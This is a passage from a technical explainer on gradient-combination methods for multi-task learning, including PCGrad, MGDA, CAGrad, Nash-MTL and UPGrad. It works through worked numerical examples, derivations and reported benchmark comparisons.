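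On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a network has to judge whether each of 40 attributes applies. PCGrad had an average error of 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for Sener and Koltun's version of MGDA when Yu and colleagues reran its code. That comparison does not show whether PCGrad improves on simply adding the losses. *Just Pick a Sign* (Chen, Luong and colleagues, 2020) compared those two methods on CelebA with a different network and found errors of 8.72% for PCGrad and 8.71% for the plain sum. It applied PCGrad only at the last shared layer to save computation, so it did not test the full method. Even so, training with PCGrad ran at a fifth of the speed of training with the plain sum. The number of task pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks, and 40 tasks make 780 pairs.

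The image experiments also make it less clear why PCGrad helps. The tragic triad is a theory of why optimisation slows or stalls, so PCGrad should make the training loss fall faster. On three tasks with indoor photographs, Yu and colleagues found that it fell at a similar rate with and without PCGrad, while the loss on new images was lower for two of the three. They suggest that PCGrad acts as a regulariser in supervised learning, helping the network generalise, and that reinforcement learning may pose different problems. Later studies examined whether any of these gains survive comparison with carefully tuned weights.

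### Other ways to alter the gradients

PCGrad does nothing when gradients agree, even if they agree less than usual. In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) saw this as a weakness in multilingual translation networks. They found that gradients for related languages, such as French and Spanish, were more similar than those for unrelated ones. Many pairs had positive cosines throughout, so PCGrad rarely changed their gradients.

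Gradient Vaccine gives each pair of tasks its own target for the cosine between their gradients. The target is a moving average of the cosines seen so far for that pair. If the current cosine is below the target, the method adds just enough of one gradient, g_j, to the other, g_i, to reach it. For example, suppose g_i is (0, 1), g_j is (1, 0), and the target is 0.6. Their cosine is 0, so the method adds 0.75 × g_j to g_i. This gives (0.75, 1), whose cosine with g_j is 0.6. With a target of zero for every pair, the rule is the same as PCGrad's.

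Wang and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. On four language pairs, translating from English, the averages were:

| Training method | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 22.48 |
| PCGrad | 22.65 |
| PCGrad, applied layer by layer | 22.87 |
| Gradient Vaccine, applied layer by layer | 23.89 |

The comparison somewhat favours Gradient Vaccine, because Wang and colleagues chose its settings on this dataset and mainly used default settings for the other methods. With the same settings, Gradient Vaccine raised the average score from 26.71 to 27.21 on a much larger set of 25 languages translated into English. Wang and colleagues did not report PCGrad's score on that set.

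Gradient sign dropout, from Chen, Luong and colleagues, works on one entry of the gradient at a time. Where the objectives disagree about the sign of an entry, the program picks a sign at random and drops the values with the other sign. The probability of keeping the positive values is their share of the total absolute value. In the running example, the first entries are 4 and −1, so the program keeps the 4 with probability 0.8. The second entries, 0 and 1, don't disagree, so the update is (4, 1) in 80% of cases and (−1, 1) in the other 20%.

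A step against (4, 1) harms the second objective, and a step against (−1, 1) harms the first. The average update is (3, 1), the same as the plain sum. Sign dropout is meant to keep the model from settling at a poor compromise. Training on the plain sum can stop where large gradients cancel, but sign dropout keeps moving the model until every gradient is zero. If no point minimises all the losses, the model never fully settles. With a single parameter, by contrast, PCGrad stops at any conflict, because the gradients point in exactly opposite directions and its update is zero. On CelebA, sign dropout had an error of 8.52%, against 8.71% for the plain sum.

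A third variant lets the user set priorities. PCGrad treats all objectives alike, so Bohn and colleagues draw one task at random, leave its gradient intact and project any gradients that conflict with it. A task that is more likely to be drawn has higher priority, but only when gradients conflict. This method loses the guarantee for two objectives. In the running example, drawing g1 gives the sum (4, 0) + (0, 1) = (4, 1), which harms objective 2. Drawing g2 gives (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3), which improves both. On a driving network that detects objects and maps the road, Bohn and colleagues report gains over PCGrad of up to 4.6% in the detection score and 3.2% in the mapping score.

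### Protecting tasks already learned

Gradient projection was in use before PCGrad in continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another and a network tends to forget old tasks as it learns new ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a method known as GEM. It stores some examples from each past task and uses them to compute a gradient g_k for each. If the new task's gradient g conflicts with any of these, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of them:

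minimise ½|g − v|² subject to v · g_k ≥ 0 for every past task k.

GEM only protects past tasks from the new one. If (4, 0) is the new task's gradient and (−1, 1) is a past task's, GEM steps against (2, 2), which improves the new task and, to first order, leaves the past task's loss unchanged. PCGrad also computes (2, 2), but it projects the other gradient too and adds the two results, so both tasks improve.

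GEM also handles several conflicts differently, by imposing all the constraints at once. Fixing one conflict therefore cannot bring back another, but GEM may find no useful step. If a is the new gradient at 120 degrees to past gradients b and c, the nearest vector that satisfies both constraints is zero, and the network learns nothing from that example. Finding the nearest vector requires solving a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rewrite it to have one unknown per past task instead of one per parameter.

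GEM was tested on 20 tasks in sequence, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy over all the tasks was 86%, compared with 53% for a network trained without protection against forgetting. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 5 percentage points on average as the network learned later ones. Training took 135 seconds instead of 11, mostly because GEM computed the gradients of all the past tasks at every step.

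A-GEM, short for averaged GEM, needs no quadratic program and is orders of magnitude faster than GEM. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaces GEM's separate constraints with a single one on the average loss over past tasks. A-GEM estimates one gradient from a random sample of the stored examples, and if the new gradient conflicts with it, a single projection is enough.

But a step that agrees with the average gradient can still harm individual tasks, as *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out. Suppose the past gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), so their average is (1.5, 0.5), and the new gradient is (1, 0). The new gradient agrees with the average, so A-GEM leaves it unchanged, and the step harms the second past task. GEM would replace it with (0.5, 0.5), which harms neither past task.

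## How does minimum-norm common descent work?

PCGrad removes conflicts one pair at a time, so with three or more objectives its step can still harm one of them. MGDA uses all the gradients at once to find the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. It stops when no direction improves them all.

### From the worst case to the shortest vector

Suppose that the parameters move by ηd, where d is a direction still to be chosen. To first order, loss i changes by η(gi · d), so the worst change is η times the largest of these inner products. Minimising that alone has no solution when a common descent direction exists, because doubling d doubles the improvement. A penalty on the length of d fixes this:

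minimise, over d, the largest of gi · d, plus ½|d|².

With a single objective, the direction is d = −g, as in ordinary gradient descent. With several objectives, it is the steepest-descent direction that Fliege and Svaiter introduced in 2000.

For a neural network, this problem has one unknown per parameter. An equivalent problem, called the dual, has only one unknown per objective. It takes three steps to get there:

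1. The largest of several numbers is also their largest weighted average, since the best choice is to put all the weight on the largest one. The worst inner product is therefore the maximum, over non-negative weights λ1, λ2, … that add up to 1, of (λ1g1 + λ2g2 + …) · d.
2. Minimising over d and then maximising over the weights can happen in either order. The minimax theorem allows the swap because the expression is linear in the weights and convex in d.
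3. Once the weights are fixed, let v = λ1g1 + λ2g2 + …. The best direction is d = −v, which gives the value −½|v|². Maximising this over the weights means making v as short as possible.

MGDA steps against v, the shortest weighted average of the gradients. The set of all weighted averages is called the convex hull of the gradients, and v is the point of the hull nearest to the origin.

Minimum-norm common descent uses the vector v from the earlier proof about Pareto stationarity, which is the point of the gradients' convex hull closest to the origin. It follows that gi · v is at least |v|² for every gradient gi, so a small enough step against v improves every objective, unless v is zero and the current parameters are Pareto stationary.

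### The formula for two objectives

With two objectives, v is the nearest point on a line segment, and the weight on g1 is

w = (g2 − g1) · g2 / |g1 − g2|²,

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The weight on g2 is 1 − w.

For g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), the numerator is 6 and the denominator is 26, so the weights are 3/13 and 10/13. The combined vector is (2/13, 10/13), or about (0.154, 0.769). Its inner product with each gradient is 8/13, or about 0.62, so both objectives improve at the same rate.

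MGDA puts all the weight on one gradient when the inner product g1 · g2 is at least that gradient's squared length. This condition can hold only for the shorter gradient (or for both, if they are identical), and never when the gradients conflict. For example, if g2 were (1, 1), the inner product would be 4 and the squared length of g2 would be 2. The nearest point to the origin would then be g2, so MGDA would step against (1, 1) and give g1 no weight. Objective 1 would still improve, twice as fast as objective 2, because the inner products of g2 with g1 and with itself are 4 and 2.

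### Why the rates are equal

To first order, every objective with positive weight improves at the same rate, as in the running example, and objectives with zero weight improve at least as fast. This is because |v|², the inner product of v with itself, is the weighted average of the numbers gi · v. None of these numbers is below |v|², so any that has positive weight must equal it.

The two bowl-shaped losses from earlier equal 2 and 0.5 at the point (1, 2). From there, a step of size 0.1 against v lowers the first by 0.060 and the second by about 0.059. The first-order estimate is a decrease of 0.062 for each.

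PCGrad divides the improvement much less evenly. Its average vector, (1, 1.5), has inner products of 4 and 0.5 with the two gradients. Scaling the MGDA vector to the same length makes both of its inner products about 1.41. The objective that PCGrad improves least therefore gains almost three times as much under MGDA, but the total improvement is smaller, at 2.83 compared with 4.5.

MGDA also handles the three gradients on which PCGrad failed, whose first two entries point 120 degrees apart and whose third entry is 0.1. Their hull is a triangle, and its nearest point to the origin is its centre, (0, 0, 0.1). A step against this vector improves all three objectives. Because MGDA depends only on the hull, adding a second copy of an objective has no effect, whereas it would double that objective's weight in a plain sum.

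### Short gradients dominate

Each gradient is itself one of the weighted averages, so v is never longer than the shortest gradient. An objective that is nearly optimized usually has a short gradient, which can slow progress on the others.

Suppose g2 in the running example shrinks to a tenth of its length, (−0.1, 0.1), while g1 stays at (4, 0). The weight on g1 falls from 23% to 2.5%, and the inner product of v with each gradient falls from 0.62 to about 0.0095. Objective 1 now improves about 65 times more slowly, although its gradient has not changed.

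In the extreme case, one gradient is zero and MGDA stops, even if another loss could still fall without any other loss rising, as in the earlier example with losses x² and y².

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection for language models that should be both helpful and harmless. They prove the equal-rate property and argue that when one objective is almost at its optimum, this property limits progress on objectives that still need work.

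The units of the losses also matter, but they have the opposite effect to the one they have in a weighted sum. If loss 1 is multiplied by 100, its gradient becomes (400, 0). MGDA then cuts loss 1's weight to 0.25%, and both losses fall at the same rate in the new units. In the original units, loss 1 falls 100 times more slowly than loss 2. Mitrevski, Filipovic and colleagues (2020), in *Momentum-based Gradient Methods in Multi-Objective Recommendation*, warn that MGDA favours objectives with a larger scale, but the geometry of the shortest vector implies the reverse.

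### Where MGDA stops

The steps shrink as the model approaches a Pareto-stationary point. For smooth losses, *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) bounds the change in the length of v by a fixed multiple of the distance the parameters move. Since v is zero at a stationary point, it must be short nearby. Liu and Vicente call its length a natural stopping criterion, but this works only with exact gradients, because noise in the gradients biases v.

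The user cannot choose which stationary point MGDA reaches. For the losses θ² and (θ − 1)², every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. At θ = 2, both gradients point the same way and the second is shorter, so MGDA follows the second alone, with v = 2(θ − 1). With a step size of 0.1, the distance to θ = 1 shrinks by 20% at each step, and the run converges to that point, where the losses are 1 and 0. A run from θ = −1 converges to θ = 0, where the losses are 0 and 1, and a run from θ = 0.7 never moves. Gradient descent on an equally weighted sum of the losses converges to θ = 0.5 from all three starting points.

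In other problems, MGDA tends to end in the middle of the front. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) tested it on an artificial problem with an inward-bending front. All ten runs gave similar, balanced trade-offs, while 100 weighted sums with random weights found only the extremes. The equal-rate property may explain MGDA's balanced results. While both weights are positive, both losses fall by the same amount at each small step, so the gap between them stays the same. Runs that start with similar losses on the two tasks will therefore end with similar losses.

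### Rescaling the gradients first

A common remedy for the dominance of short gradients is to rescale them before looking for the shortest vector. The rescaled gradients then all have the same inner product with v, as long as their weights are positive, so each original objective improves in proportion to whatever its gradient was divided by. The running example, with current losses of 2 and 0.5, gives:

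| Gradients divided by | Combined vector | Improvement of objective 1 relative to objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0.154, 0.769) | 1 |
| their length | (0.146, 0.354) | 2.8 |
| their squared length | (0.077, 0.115) | 8 |
| the current loss | (0.4, 0.8) | 4 |

Dividing each gradient by its length makes them equally long, so with two objectives the weights on the rescaled gradients are always one half each. The step then has the same direction as GradNorm's when GradNorm's target lengths are all equal. If g2 shrinks to a tenth of its length, this direction does not change and objective 1 improves as fast as before. However, v no longer gets shorter as an objective approaches its minimum, so a fixed step size can overshoot.

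Dividing each gradient by its squared length before finding the minimum-norm combination gives the same direction as PCGrad whenever two gradients conflict. This is because both methods improve each objective in proportion to its gradient's squared length, and only one direction in the plane of the two gradients does that. Li and colleagues divide by either the length or the squared length, and prove that the improvements are proportional to whichever one they divide by.

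Mitrevski and colleagues divide each loss's gradient by that loss's value at the start of training. Each loss with positive weight then falls by the same fraction of its starting value, and changing a loss's units has no effect. This does not help with an objective that is close to its minimum, because its gradient shrinks while the divisor stays fixed.

### MGDA in deep networks

Sener and Koltun had to overcome two obstacles to use MGDA on deep networks. One was finding the shortest vector. Existing algorithms for the nearest point of a hull were designed for many points in two or three dimensions, but a network has a handful of gradients with millions of entries each. They used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves the weights step by step:

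1. Compute the inner product of every pair of gradients once, and start with equal weights.
2. Find the objective whose gradient has the smallest inner product with the current weighted average.
3. Shift weight towards this objective, using the two-objective formula with the current average in place of the other gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shift is close to zero or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

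After the first step, the program works only with a small table of inner products, so the number of parameters no longer matters. In the running example, one round is enough. The starting average, (1.5, 0.5), has inner products of 6 and −1 with the gradients, so the program shifts weight to objective 2. The two-objective formula then gives the weights 3/13 and 10/13.

The other obstacle was the amount of computation needed to find the gradients, because each task needs its own backward pass through the shared part of the network. In most multi-task networks, a shared encoder turns the input into an internal representation, which each task's separate output part then uses. By the chain rule, the length of the combined gradient for the shared parameters is at most the length of the combined gradient for the representation, times a factor that does not depend on the task weights. Sener and Koltun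 therefore choose the task weights that minimise this upper bound. The program finds the gradient of each loss with respect to the representation, computes the task weights from these gradients, and makes a single backward pass through the encoder.

With 40 tasks, this approximation cut training time from 430 hours to 16. The average error was 8.25%, slightly lower than the 8.33% for exact MGDA.

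Sener and Koltun state a theorem that the approximation still gives a common descent direction, or zero at a Pareto-stationary point, if the matrix linking the shared parameters to the representation has full rank. Only the part about stationary points is sound. The proof of the descent part assumes that if two vectors have a non-negative inner product, it stays non-negative when a positive definite matrix is placed between them, which is not true in general.

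The running example gives a counterexample if (4, 0) and (−1, 1) are the gradients with respect to a representation whose two entries are 3θ1 and θ2. The Jacobian of the representation has full rank, and the weights are 3/13 and 10/13 as before. The gradients with respect to the parameters are (12, 0) and (−3, 1), so the combined gradient is (6/13, 10/13). Its inner product with (−3, 1) is −8/13, so the step harms objective 2. Exact MGDA, applied to the parameter gradients, would improve both objectives.

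Sener and Koltun compared the approximate method with alternatives on three datasets. MultiMNIST contains images of two overlapping handwritten digits, one at the top left and one at the bottom right, and the network must identify both. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Cityscapes contains street scenes, in which the network labels every pixel, separates individual objects and estimates depth.

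| Training method | MultiMNIST accuracy, left and right digit (%) | CelebA average error (%) | Cityscapes pixel-labelling score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 97.23 and 95.90 | 8.77 | 60.68 |
| Equal weights | 96.46 and 94.99 | 9.62 | 54.59 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 96.47 and 95.29 | 9.53 | 64.21 |
| GradNorm | 96.27 and 94.84 | 8.44 | 64.81 |
| MGDA with the upper bound | 97.26 and 95.90 | 8.25 | 66.63 |

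On MultiMNIST, MGDA was the only joint method to match separate networks, and no fixed weights that Sener and Koltun tried came close. On Cityscapes, it was also the best method for the other two tasks. These results did much to bring multi-objective optimisation into deep learning, but the later tests described above cast doubt on the CelebA figures. Yu and colleagues got a higher error when they reran the MGDA code, and Chen, Luong and colleagues got a much lower error from a plain sum with a different network.

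### Steering towards a chosen trade-off

Running MGDA from several starting points gives no control over where on the front the runs end. Lin and colleagues' Pareto MTL adds that control by dividing the space of losses into regions and searching each one separately.

The user supplies a set of preference vectors, each of which represents a ratio between the losses. For two tasks these could be (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). A model belongs to the region of the vector that makes the smallest angle with its losses. To stay in the region of vector u_k, the losses L = (L1, L2, …) must satisfy

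(u_j − u_k) · L ≤ 0 for every other preference vector u_j.

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the losses, some with negative weights, so it has a gradient like any other loss. Training for a region has two stages. In the first, the program applies MGDA only to the constraints that the model violates, until the model enters the region or reaches a step limit. In the second, it applies MGDA to all the losses and any constraints that the model is about to violate.

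Suppose that the losses are 2 and 0.5, with the gradients of the running example, and the user wants the balanced region around (0.71, 0.71). The loss vector is closer in angle to (1, 0) than to (0.71, 0.71), so the model violates one constraint, whose left-hand side is 0.29L1 − 0.71L2. Its gradient is about (1.88, −0.71). A step against this gradient lowers loss 1 and raises loss 2. Plain MGDA is designed not to raise any loss, but here loss 2 must rise to reach the chosen ratio.

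Lin and colleagues tested Pareto MTL on a network that estimates the position and orientation of a car's camera from its images. Three preference vectors gave errors ranging from 7.29 metres and 2.34 degrees to 8.41 metres and 1.77 degrees. They also trained with three sets of fixed weights, and each result was worse on both measures than one of Pareto MTL's. Three sets of weights is a small search, though. Pareto MTL also needs a separate training run for each region.

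Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that the second stage can move the model out of its region, and that the number of preference vectors needed grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Their method is meant to reach an exact ratio of losses. The user gives a positive number r_i for each task, and the target is the point on the front where r1L1 = r2L2 = … .

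The method first balances the losses and then lowers them. If the losses are 2 and 0.5 and the user wants them equal, the nearest equal pair is (1.25, 1.25), so the program looks for a step that lowers loss 1 and raises loss 2 at the same rate. Unlike MGDA, the method allows negative weights on the gradients. In the running example, the weights are about −0.09 and −0.56. Once the ratio is nearly right, the program switches to steps that reduce each loss in proportion to its size, which preserves the ratio.

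A variant starts from a model already on the front and moves along it, raising some losses and lowering others, until it reaches the chosen ratio. Mahapatra and Rajan prove convergence from random starting points under assumptions they describe as mild. However, some fronts contain no point with the ratio the user wants, so the method cannot reach it.

Both methods train a new model, or continue training an old one, for each preference. *Controllable Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2020) avoids this by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a preference vector as input and outputs the parameters of the main model. The user can change the trade-off after training, but the resulting models are not guaranteed to lie on the true Pareto front.

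## Can an update follow the average gradient and still protect every objective?

A step against the average gradient lowers the average loss but can harm one objective. MGDA harms none of them, but an objective with a small gradient can slow it almost to a halt. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) compromises by choosing, from the vectors within a set distance of the average gradient, the one that maximises the smallest improvement across objectives. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a method that still minimises the average loss, because MGDA and PCGrad can stop anywhere on the Pareto set.

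### The CAGrad step

Let g0 be the average of the gradients. CAGrad solves the problem

maximise, over d, the smallest of gi · d, subject to |d − g0| ≤ c|g0|,

and then steps against d, so a positive inner product means that an objective improves. The user chooses the number c, which sets how far d may stray from the average.

The dual problem follows from the same steps as MGDA's and again has only one unknown per objective. Let g_w = w1g1 + w2g2 + … be a weighted average of the gradients. For fixed weights, the permitted d with the largest inner product with g_w is g0 plus a step of the maximum length, c|g0|, in the direction of g_w, so d = g0 + c|g0| g_w/|g_w|. That inner product is g_w · g0 + c|g0||g_w|. The program searches for the weights that minimize this value and puts them into the formula for d.

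In the running example, g0 is (1.5, 0.5) and its length is about 1.58. With c = 0.5, d may therefore lie up to 0.79 from the average. If w is the weight on g1, the quantity to minimise is

7w − 1 + 0.79 √(26w² − 12w + 2),

which is smallest at w = 0. The whole correction therefore runs along g2, the gradient of the objective that the average step harms. This gives d = (1.5, 0.5) + 0.79 × (−0.71, 0.71), or about (0.94, 1.06). Its inner products with g1 and g2 are 3.76 and 0.12, so both objectives improve, the second only slightly.

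### How much c has to be

| c | Step against | Inner product with g1 | Inner product with g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.50, 0.50) | 6 | −1 |
| 0.4 | (1.05, 0.95) | 4.21 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | (0.61, 1.39) | 2.42 | 0.79 |

With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss. With c = 0.4, it still harms objective 2, but much less. A correction of length c|g0| can raise the update's inner product with g2 by at most c|g0||g2|. To avoid harming objective 2, the correction must raise this inner product from g2 · g0 = −1 to at least 0, so c must be at least 1/(|g0||g2|), which is about 0.447. With two objectives, this threshold is always minus the cosine of the angle between the average gradient and the gradient it conflicts with.

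That cosine can be arbitrarily close to −1. For the gradients (2, 0) and (−8, 2), the average is (−3, 1), and objective 1 gets worse unless c is at least 0.949. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) uses gradients of this kind to prove that no c below 1 protects every objective in all cases.

Setting c to 1 or more would prevent it, but CAGrad could then stop at Pareto-stationary points that are not stationary points of the average loss, as MGDA can. When c is below 1, the inner product of d with g0 is at least (1 − c)|g0|², so every step lowers the average loss to first order, and CAGrad can stop only at stationary points of that loss. Liu and colleagues show that CAGrad becomes MGDA in the limit as c grows. In the running example, its direction already matches MGDA's once c reaches about 1.04.

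### Tests of CAGrad

Liu and colleagues trained networks to perform several tasks on indoor photographs and several on street scenes. They report how much worse each network did than separate single-task networks, averaged over the tasks' measures.

| Training method | Indoor photographs (NYU-v2) | Street scenes (Cityscapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.59% worse | 22.60% worse |
| PCGrad | 3.97% worse | 18.29% worse |
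| MGDA | 1.38% worse | 44.14% worse |
| CAGrad | 0.20% worse | 11.64% worse |

They tried nine values of c on each dataset and kept the one that gave the lowest average training loss. The chosen c was 0.4 for the indoor photographs and 0.2 for the street scenes. This tuning gave CAGrad some advantage, since PCGrad and MGDA have no such setting and the weighted sum kept its equal weights. Both values of c are below the threshold in the running example, so the best versions of CAGrad were ones that tolerate a fair amount of conflict.

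On the Meta-World robot tasks, CAGrad's success rate was 83% on the set of 10 tasks and 52% on the set of 50. PCGrad reached 72% and 50%, and plain joint training reached 49% and 36%. Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad solved every task in the smaller set, so these figures depend heavily on the experimental setup. A faster version of CAGrad computes separate gradients for only a few randomly chosen tasks at each step. It did about as well, at 82% and 50%, and ran two to five times as fast as PCGrad.

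CAGrad shares a weakness with the average gradient: it depends on the units of the losses. If loss 1 is multiplied by 100, the average gradient points almost exactly along g1 and the threshold for c rises to about 0.71, so a step with c = 0.5 harms objective 2. The user can also give the objectives unequal weights in g0. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models and limits the correction so that it does not override those weights.

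### The step as a bargain

Nash-MTL removes the dependence on units altogether. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each objective as a player in a negotiation over the next step. The possible agreements are all vectors d up to a fixed length, player i's payoff is gi · d, and if the players fail to agree, the model stays where it is and every payoff is zero. The mathematician John Nash showed that, for two players, only one solution to such a problem satisfies four conditions, and later work extended this to more players:

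- No other agreement gives one player more without giving another less.
- The order of the players makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen leaves the outcome the same.
- Rescaling a player's payoff does not change the agreement.

The last condition makes the units irrelevant. Navon and colleagues call it the only condition that is not natural for training a network, but defend it because without it a single large gradient can dominate.

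Nash's solution is the agreement with the largest product of payoffs, (g1 · d)(g2 · d)…. To find it, take the logarithm of the product, whose gradient with respect to d is the sum of the vectors gi/(gi · d). At the best d of the permitted length, this sum must point along d. Up to its length, d is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients in which

α_i = 1/(gi · d).

An objective that gains little from the step gets a large weight. In the running example, the weights are about 0.46 and 1.31, which gives d = (0.54, 1.31). The inner products of d with g1 and g2 are 2.16 and 0.77, the reciprocals of the weights.

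Navon and colleagues call the result proportionally fair, meaning that if any other step of the same length were taken instead, the percentage changes in the objectives' improvements would average below zero. A step of that length in MGDA's direction would improve objective 2 by 45% more and objective 1 by 49% less. PCGrad's direction would do the reverse.

With two objectives, the Nash weights are inversely proportional to the gradients' lengths, so the update has the same direction as the sum of the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1. The Nash direction can differ from that of the scaled sum only with three or more objectives. In the earlier example, the gradients are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), and following their plain sum harms the third objective. Maximizing the product of payoffs gives the third objective 1.87 times the weight of each of the others, and all three improve.

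Users cannot prioritize an objective by multiplying its loss by a constant, because the rule cancels the constant. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) lets them set priorities by raising each payoff to a positive power p_i, where the powers add up to 1. With powers of 0.8 and 0.2 in the running example, objective 1 improves 9.4 times as fast as objective 2, instead of 2.8 times, and both still improve.

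Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on QM9, a quantum-chemistry dataset. The joint networks all did much worse than separate ones, by an average of 178% with equal weights, 126% with PCGrad, 113% with CAGrad and 62% with Nash-MTL. A simple baseline that, like Nash-MTL, ignores the scale of the losses was 78% worse, so most of Nash-MTL's gain over equal weights came from removing the effect of units rather than from the bargaining.

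Nash-MTL also has practical drawbacks. With three or more objectives, it has to approximate the weights by solving a series of optimisation problems. Navon and colleagues update the weights only once every few steps, which made training on QM9 up to ten times faster but sometimes gave noticeably worse results. Sener and Koltun's shortcut of taking gradients with respect to the shared representation gave much worse results.

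Another drawback is that the steps do not shrink near a Pareto-stationary point. Each weight times its payoff equals 1, and summing over K objectives gives |d|² = K, however close the gradients are to cancelling. In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) saw this constant length in their experiments. They left the method out of a fair-classification test because it was unstable, and used a version that rescales the weights to sum to 1. Quinton and Rey could not verify the proof of the formula for the weights, and they say the official code may not match the stated objective. The formula holds in the running example, so the doubt about the code matters more for the published results.

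Hu, Ho and Yu also show how Nash-MTL relates to the older methods. Suppose we choose d to maximise some average of the improvements minus ½|d|². The arithmetic mean gives the average gradient, the geometric mean gives the direction of Nash-MTL, and the minimum gives MGDA.

### Projecting onto the directions that harm no objective

Quinton and Rey start from the set of all vectors that conflict with none of the gradients, called the dual cone. In the running example, it contains every (x, y) with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The update in this set closest to the average gradient is (1, 1), so this is as close as an update can stay to the average without harming either objective. It leaves objective 2 unchanged to first order. CAGrad gives the same vector when c is at its threshold.

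Their own method, UPGrad (unconflicting projection of gradients), projects each gradient onto the dual cone separately and then averages the results. Each projection is the same calculation that GEM uses to protect past tasks, except that the constraints come from the current objectives. To project gi, UPGrad finds the shortest weighted sum of the gradients in which gi has a weight of at least 1 and the others have weights of at least 0.

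For g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), the projections are (2, 2) and (0, 1), the same vectors that PCGrad computes, and their average is (1, 1.5). The two methods compute the same vectors for any two gradients. If the gradients conflict, removing from g1 its component along g2 leaves a vector whose inner product with each gradient is non-negative, so it already lies in the dual cone. If they do not conflict, neither method changes them. With two objectives, UPGrad therefore differs from PCGrad only in averaging the resulting vectors instead of summing them.

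With three objectives, the methods differ because UPGrad imposes all the constraints at once. PCGrad usually harms one objective when given the earlier gradients 120 degrees apart with a third entry of 0.1. UPGrad changes a = (1, 0, 0.1) to about (0.06, 0, 0.29) and treats the other two gradients in the same way. The average of the three results is about (0, 0, 0.29), which improves all three objectives.

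Even averaged over its random projection orders, PCGrad's update can harm an objective. For the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1), no step improves all three objectives, and UPGrad stops. Quinton and Rey calculate that PCGrad's expected update is (0.6, 0), which harms the third objective.

UPGrad also avoids MGDA's trouble with short gradients. If one gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, its projection shrinks by the same factor and the other projections do not change. When this happens to g2 in the running example, UPGrad's vector becomes (1, 1.05). Objective 1 improves as fast as before, but objective 2's improvement falls by a factor of 100.

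Quinton and Rey use "Jacobian descent" for any method that turns the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the objectives' gradients, into a single update. They tested several such methods on six small image datasets, treating the loss on each training image as a separate objective and tuning the step size separately for every method. On satellite images, UPGrad reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for the plain average. On the other five datasets, the two were within half a percentage point of each other. MGDA did far worse than the average on all six. These objectives conflict only moderately, as Quinton and Rey acknowledge, so the test shows little about objectives that conflict strongly.

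### Limiting the weight of any one gradient

Protecting every objective is not always desirable. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model by sending in their gradients. A malicious participant can send the negative of someone else's gradient. MGDA then gives each of these two gradients a weight close to one half, so they cancel and training almost stops.

Like MGDA, Hu, Ho and Yu's capped version finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, but no weight may exceed a limit. With m objectives, a limit of 1/m gives the plain average and a limit of 1 gives MGDA. CAGrad connects the same two endpoints by a different path. In a test with ten participants and a dataset of small photographs, the capped version was substantially more accurate under attack and about as accurate without one. However, capped MGDA can harm an objective. In the running example, a limit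 of 0.6 gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and a step against (1, 0.6), which makes objective 2 worse.

### The same two gradients under each method

| Method | Step against | Inner product with g1 | Inner product with g2 | Weights on g1 and g2 | g1's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Capped MGDA, limit 0.6 | (1, 0.6) | 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 40% |
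| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (1.05, 0.95) | 4.21 | −0.11 | 0.5 and 0.95 | 35% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 | 0.5 and 1.06 | 32% |
| UPGrad, or PCGrad averaged | (1, 1.5) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 and 1.5 | 29% |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 2.16 | 0.77 | 0.46 and 1.31 | 26% |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 23% |

The step size can compensate for the vectors' different lengths, so the last column is the fairest comparison. Any weighted sum of the gradients improves both objectives when g1's share is between 20% and 33%. The methods differ only in where their g1 share falls relative to that range.

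Except for gradient sign dropout, each of these updates is a gradient step on a weighted sum of the losses, with the weights recomputed each time. Quinton and Rey's software therefore first computes the inner products between the gradients, without storing the gradients themselves, and works out the weights from those. It then makes one ordinary backward pass on the weighted loss, treating the weights as constants. For UPGrad, this cut memory use by 87% to 93%. Gradient sign dropout chooses separately for each entry of the gradient, so it can produce vectors that no weighted sum of the gradients gives.

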